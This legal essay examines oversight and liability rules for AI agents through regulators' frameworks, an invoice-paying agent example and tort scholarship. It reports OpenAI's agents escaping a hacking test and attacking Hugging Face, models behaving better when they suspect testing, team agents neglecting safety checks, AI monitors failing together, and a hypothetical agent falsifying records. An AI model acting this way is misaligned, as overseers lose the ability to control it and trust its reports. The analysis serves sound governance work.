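FINRA included a section on AI agents in its annual oversight report in December 2025. The first danger it lists is that an agent may act without a person's approval. An agent may also act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", and a long chain of steps can make its results "difficult to trace or explain". FINRA adds that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Seven months later, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents went outside the test to look for information about it.

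A FINRA report suggests that brokers consider where a person should have to approve an agent's actions, how to record what the agent does, and how to restrict its behaviour and its access to systems and data. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rule applies whatever technology a broker uses, so FINRA could punish a broker for leaving an agent unsupervised. It punished Robinhood in a similar case, which involved approval bots much simpler than today's agents.

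#### Singapore

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to do four things:

- "Assess and bound the risks upfront", by choosing suitable tasks and limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, by deciding at which points a person must approve what the agent does next.
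- Use technical controls throughout an agent's life, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Give the people who use agents enough information and training to use them responsibly.

The framework is voluntary, although an organisation that ignores it can still be liable under the ordinary law.

Its approach to approval is more practical than having a person check everything. If a company's purchasing agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If only 20 of those actions spend money or delete records, a person can review them in 20 minutes. But the company then has to trust its own list of risky actions. The dangerous step at Hugging Face was one that OpenAI had meant to make impossible, so it would not have been on such a list. An automatic limit on where agents can connect, with an alarm when one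 gets past it, handles that problem better than an approval step.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these sources that will impose legal duties of human oversight. These duties were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

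Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. An agent that acts by itself for hours therefore needs stronger oversight than software that makes one recommendation at a time. Article 14 also requires a stop control that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping safely may be harder than stopping quickly for an agent that has started several tasks on other companies' systems, because a half-finished payment or file transfer can do damage.

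Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. For example, an employer that uses an agent in 2028 to find candidates, rank them and send rejections must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the agent is putting candidates' rights at risk, for instance by rejecting nearly everyone over 50, it must suspend the agent and inform the developer and the authorities. An American court would treat the same warning sign as evidence of negligence.

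The two articles do not mention agents and apply only to high-risk uses, so they cover a recruitment agent but generally not one that books holidays. They would probably not have covered OpenAI's test even if they had been in force in July. Measuring a model's hacking ability is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system is released, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to keep its test out of the real world, but the agents escaped, so lawyers would argue over whether the exemption depends on what the developer intended or on what happened.

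## Which of the older tests fit AI agents, and which do not?

Few of the written rules on AI agents are binding yet, so a judge in a case about an agent will mostly borrow tests from cases on trading systems, cars and automated decisions. Most of those systems did one kind of task, while an agent can do many kinds, faster than anyone can read about them.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices and update its supplier records. In an eight-hour day the agent takes 10,000 actions, or about one every three seconds. Around 1,500 are payments and 40 are changes to a supplier's bank details. The rest are smaller steps, such as opening an e-mail or matching an invoice to an order. The company mainly worries that the agent will act on an e-mail from a fraudster posing as a supplier, change the bank details and pay the fraudster.

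| Test | Where it comes from | Does it fit this agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Knight, Citigroup | Yes |
| Use only in suitable settings | *Benavides* | With changes, but fails for a general-purpose agent |
| Stop control | EU and UK trading rules | With changes |
| Alerts someone must act on | Citigroup | With changes |
| Competent reviewer | Uber drivers' case | Fails for single actions, works for plans and exceptions |
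| Error measurement | Rite Aid | Yes, for common errors |
| Response to warnings | Two Sigma, Robodebt | Yes, with less time to respond |
| Records | Uber drivers' case, Rite Aid | Yes, with more to record |

### Limits, settings and stops

Hard limits need the least adapting because they work the same way whoever sends the payment. Payment software that rejects anything over $50,000 will do so however convincing the invoice is. The limit has to be in a system the agent has no permission to edit. The company also needs a cap on the day's total, since 1,500 payments of $40,000 would each be under the limit but add up to $60 million. To avoid limits as loose as Merrill Lynch's, it should base each supplier's limit on what that supplier usually bills.

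The claimants in *Benavides* wanted Autopilot to work only on the roads Tesla had intended it for. A company that uses an agent to process invoices can similarly give it access only to the invoice system. But a car can look up what class of road it is on, and no software can recognise an unusual invoice as reliably. A fraudulent e-mail arrives in the same inbox as a genuine one. Because the company can't list the situations the agent will meet, it has to restrict what the agent can access. A general-purpose agent with a web browser and an e-mail account can access almost anything, so this test does little to restrain it.

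The invoice agent needs a stop control like the one trading firms must have, but a payment is hard to recover once it has left the bank. If the company holds each payment for two hours, about 375 will be waiting at any time in the middle of the day, and an employee who stops the agent can cancel them all.

The stop control must also stop any agents that the first one has started. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses these "subagents", each of which can malfunction separately. In common law, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal (the person the agent acts for) appears to consent, or in an emergency. The company could build the consent rule into the system, so that the agent cannot start another without an employee's approval.

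### Alerts and the people who read them

If a reviewer needs three minutes to compare an invoice with the order and decide, and works seven hours a day, the staff required depends on how many actions raise an alert:

| Share of actions that raise an alert | Alerts a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (approve everything) | 10,000 | 500 | 72 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 8 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
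| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 1, part-time |

A company that hired 72 people to approve everything would have little reason to use the agent, and those people might not catch much. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe.

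Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was justifying a switch to automatic approval, and the test used programmers' commands rather than invoices, but the decline resembles the one Mackworth found in his 1948 clock experiment. At an alert rate of 1%, the company's only invoice reviewer would reach 50 alerts by the middle of each day.

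So the competent reviewer described in European data-protection cases is a poor check on single actions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, although some rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch. If the invoice agent wants to merge 300 duplicate supplier records, the company should have an employee examine the proposal once instead of approving 300 edits.

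An alert also has to do more than it did at Citigroup, where it only had to make someone look. The invoice agent would take about 200 more actions, including some 30 payments, in the ten minutes an employee might take to get to an alert. The alert should therefore pause the activity that triggered it, so that a slow response delays invoices but doesn't lose money.

### The Hand formula and a phone call

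One precaution is to hold any change to a supplier's bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. Forty ten-minute calls a day take just under seven hours, so this needs one full-time employee, at perhaps $70,000 a year.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $3 billion in losses from "business email compromise" in 2025, a category that includes fraud of this kind. TrendFlows puts the total at $3.046 billion across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. That average is only a rough guide, because a few huge losses can raise it and many small ones go unreported.

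Suppose 100 fraudulent requests reach the agent each year and it acts on two of them. The expected loss is 2 × $123,000, or $246,000. If the phone calls catch 90% of these frauds, they prevent $221,400 of that loss and cost $70,000, so under the Hand formula a careful company would make them. That would leave $24,600 of expected loss. Having 72 people approve every action would cost about $5 million a year and, at the catch rate in Anthropic's test, would prevent about $3,300 of that.

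| Method | Staff hours a day | Fraudulent bank changes caught | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 500 | About 14% | About 14% caught |
| Check 200 random actions afterwards | 10 | 2%, usually after payment | 2% caught, but shows how common they are |
| Phone before changing bank details | 7 | 90% (assumed) | None caught |

The phone call is by far the best protection against this fraud, but it does nothing about duplicate payments or wrong amounts, so the company also needs sampling.

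A court might never do this calculation in a negligence case. If the company pays a fraudster, it usually still owes the supplier, so it bears most of the loss. The supplier can sue for the debt under its contract without proving that anyone supervised the agent badly. If the late payment ruins one of the supplier's own creditors, negligence law rarely covers that creditor's purely financial loss. The calculation is more useful here to the company's board, or to a regulator that requires "reasonably designed" controls.

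### Errors, warnings and records

The invoice company can easily measure its agent's error rate, which Rite Aid never did for its alerts. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, a random sample of 200 a day should turn up about five errors a week, and the chance of finding none in a week is less than 1%. But if only two of the year's 2.5 million actions are frauds, a full year of this sampling has only about a 4% chance of including either one. A low measured error rate is therefore good evidence that the agent handles routine work well, but it provides almost no evidence about rare disasters.

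The duty to act on a warning applies to agents with little change, but a company has less time to act. If an agent takes 50,000 actions a week and a known fault spoils one in 1,000, it will make about 50 more mistakes each week until someone fixes it. A company with this agent could hardly justify taking four weeks to fix the fault, let alone the more than four years Two Sigma took to address a known weakness. A warning may also concern other companies, because every copy of a model may misread the same type of invoice, while a clerk's misreading may not be repeated by clerks at other firms. A developer that hears of the fault from one customer should warn the others.

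An agent can record everything it does, which Uber's reviewers in Kraków did not do. But a list of 10,000 actions a day won't show a court why the agent made a payment. The company should also keep the e-mail or invoice the agent was acting on, the version of the model, its permissions at the time, and any request from another agent. The agent can record its reasons too, but they may not be what led to the action, so a court should treat them with the same caution as a witness's explanation after an accident.

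### When nobody can list what the agent might do

Knight's router could do little besides send share orders, whereas an AI agent that pays invoices may also be able to write code, negotiate a discount or persuade someone to help it. Any list of forbidden actions will leave something out, so permissions should list what the agent may do and block everything else.

The range of possible actions also makes it hard to define a good enough agent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons why comparing an agent's error rate with that of competent people often fails. If nearly all doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, the model will match the profession's error rate because the profession relies on it. And for some tasks there is no comparable human, as when a general-purpose assistant that runs a house malfunctions and burns it down.

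The invoice agent is an easier case because accounts clerks have long done this work. A court could compare how the agent and clerks handle duplicate payments, at least while enough clerks still do the job. If the agent deleted 500 suppliers to tidy up the records, the court could not make that comparison, because clerks don't do that.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with individual agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but kept less closely to the standards of conduct their developer had trained into them.

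In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the reason. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required 27 cases with no false alarms would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

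The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's program did. With the two weakest models, the gaps were one and five points. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the most capable model had the smallest gap, three points. A company therefore can't use a model's capability, or a team's results on another task, to predict how safely the team will work.

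Much of the sepsis gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they found, because they kept to their own part of the job. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

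Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager first write down what safety required.

All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers designed the tasks so that the agents could not meet every demand. They also compared teams with a single agent, whose choice was not necessarily right. Still, the finding matters for the invoice company if it uses one agent to read e-mails, a second to update supplier records and a third to make payments. Each agent could do its own job correctly and the company could still pay a fraudster, because no agent had to check whether the bank details were genuine. Testing the three separately would miss this. The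 PRA criticised Citigroup for a similar gap, because the firm never followed an order through all its systems.

Appointing an agent as safety lead does not make it legally responsible, so the company would still need a person who answers for the result. Agents can also learn the wrong thing from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent in the attack on Hugging Face that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

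Responsibility is harder to trace when the agents belong to different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law student, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, even though one company's agent often hands work to another's. If a supplier's billing agent and the company's paying agent agree on a wrong amount, neither company may have a full record of how it happened. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), an Australian government report, sets out a framework for agents that work across organisations.

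### AI systems as monitors

Another AI system might be able to oversee an agent when people cannot keep up with it. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as the session went on. A court that required a human to review each command in that test would have required the less effective safeguard.

But the older cases give little guidance on a monitor that can fail for the same reason as the system it watches. Kolt warns that AI monitors carry the same risks as other agents, and that people may trust agents more because they are monitored, which makes a failure more damaging. Suppose the invoice company uses two monitors and each misses 11% of harmful actions. Together they miss about 1.2% if they fail independently, but the full 11% if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. A company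 that relies on AI monitors should have to show how often they fail together, and should test them against its own agent's mistakes.

A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. If the agent takes about 10,000 harmless actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, which brings back the problem of reviewer fatigue.

### Agents that suspect a test

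Some AI models write during a safety test that they may be being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar problem because engineers had programmed them to recognise emissions tests, and that intent made the company's fault easy to see. An AI model may behave differently during tests without anyone having intended it.

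This can reverse the result of the Hand formula. Suppose a company tests its agent on 1,000 obviously artificial scam e-mails and the agent acts on one. With 100 real attempts a year, the company would expect one fraud every ten years, an average loss of $12,300 a year, and might reasonably decide not to spend $70,000 on phone calls. If the agent in fact acts on 2% of real attempts, the expected loss is $246,000 a year, which is more than the calls cost.

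A company might escape blame for relying on a test it had no reason to doubt. A developer that had seen its model remark on being tested could less easily defend relying on the same result, because the remark is a red flag about the test. A random sample of the agent's finished work is safer evidence, because the agent did that work before anyone chose what to check. Sampling therefore matters more for agents than it did for Rite Aid's cameras.

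### What legal scholars propose

#### Objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that because today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, courts should judge the people who design and use them by objective standards, such as reasonable care. In general, replacing a person with an AI agent should not lower the duty of care. If a careful clerk would have phoned the supplier, the invoice company can't excuse its failure to do so on the grounds that an AI agent has replaced the clerk.

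Where the law now requires knowledge or intention, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the designers and users acted reasonably. The nonprofit suing OpenAI under California's computer crime law might then not have to prove that the company acted "knowingly". Ayres and Balkin argue that requiring a guilty mind protects human liberty, which a program does not have. But they also say that people are always the real parties in interest. A person who could go to prison for what an agent did does have liberty to protect, so the proposal is easier to accept for damages than for crimes.

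In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts use a list of factors to treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and formed their own strategies. Their approach could help where the Singapore court's approach in *B2C2* does not. The judges in that case could examine why a programmer had chosen a price, but nobody chooses each thing that a trained model will do. If the invoice agent falsified a record to hide a missed payment, a court following Gervais and Nay could consider whether this amounted to deceit. Under Ayres and Balkin's general approach, the court would skip that question and consider whether the company had taken reasonable care, which is probably easier to prove.

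#### Agency law

Kolt compares AI agents with the human agents, such as employees and brokers, that agency law has governed for centuries. The comparison helps identify the right questions about the invoice agent, including whether it may change a supplier's payment terms and when it must tell the company about its actions. But Kolt thinks the usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on AI agents. Bonuses and fines don't give a program a reason to behave differently, and checking everything it does would defeat the purpose of using it. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to settle who is liable.

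Kolt also suggests that the problem with human agents is usually motivation and the problem with AI agents is often competence. That describes an agent that misreads an invoice, but not the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were highly competent and pursued something OpenAI had not asked for. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also criticizes proposals based on agency law for relying on the common law and leaving out civil law and other legal systems. Those proposals would give limited help to a company that uses the same agent in London and Paris.

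#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the invoice company or its AI supplier would pay for the harm the agent caused, no matter how careful either had been. Courts would not need to decide whether oversight was adequate, so the tests above would matter mainly to insurers setting premiums.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supports strict liability for advanced AI. He argues that negligence would only require developers to adopt well-established safety practices, while having to pay for every harm would also give them a reason to look for new ones. He is right about precautions that nobody has invented, since a claimant cannot blame a defendant for omitting them. But he overstates the point for precautions that exist but that few firms use. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held a tug owner liable for omitting one.

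Weil would also add punitive damages for near misses, because a developer that caused a catastrophe could never pay for it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $2 billion. Divided among the victims, that would give each a further $20 million in punitive damages.

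The total would be 200 times the ordinary compensation, and it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury chose 0.02% instead, the award would fall by $1.8 billion. Weil accepts that the estimate is difficult, but replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before anything has gone wrong. He also acknowledges that current law generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. His framework, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarises it, includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

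Several recent articles oppose a single strict rule. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose different risks. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different uses and harms. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that, once we account for insurance, strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Together they make a good case against applying strict liability to the invoice agent, whose risks are ordinary and whose precautions are well known. Weil's argument is stronger for tests of dangerous models, where nobody yet knows which precautions work.

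#### Negligence with additions

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises the common assumption that AI is too unusual for existing liability rules. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, partly because it can cover agents that a company uses only internally, which product liability generally does not cover. But he thinks courts need to extend it in two ways.

The first concerns purely financial loss. Under present negligence law, a developer may owe nothing if its carelessly developed sales agent defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts, such as fraud, that would be serious wrongs if a person committed them. He cites a case in which New York's highest court let a charity sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had committed fraud. The bank allegedly knew or should have known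 that the employee might do so.

He also imagines a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend money investigating the threat. This is close to what happened to Hugging Face. Ordinary tort law gives the owner no remedy, so a court would have to borrow the standard from computer crime law.

The second addition would help claimants who lack technical evidence. If an agent had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer careless without further proof. One sign of a malfunction would be conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it. Ramakrishnan takes this idea from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes designing agents to obey the law.

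Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that developers give safety software goals such as "do not crash", so under a malfunction rule every crash looks like a malfunction, however good the software. A developer that adds a safeguard would then pay a "perfection tax" each time the safeguard failed. His objection concerns strict product liability, where a malfunction can settle the question of fault. It is weaker against Ramakrishnan's main version of the rule, in which the jury may infer carelessness but the developer can still show that it was careful.

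Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability is not enough, because any liability for harm gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers, and damages do little to deter a company that could not pay them. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

If negligence remains the main test, a jury would ordinarily decide what a careful developer does, as Lawfare explains. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi examines whether courts should instead defer to the customs of the people who build AI, as they do with doctors and lawyers. The profession would then set the standard, as a review in Jotwell points out, and that standard would rise as practice improved. Sharma (2025) doubts that changing the standard of care would reform AI development unless engineers also had self-governing institutions and a different culture.

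If California had sued for negligence, the choice of standard could have decided the case. Under a professional standard, OpenAI's reply that other labs have the same problem would be a strong defence if those labs contained their tests no better than OpenAI did. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, that reply would be no more conclusive than the tug owner's defence.
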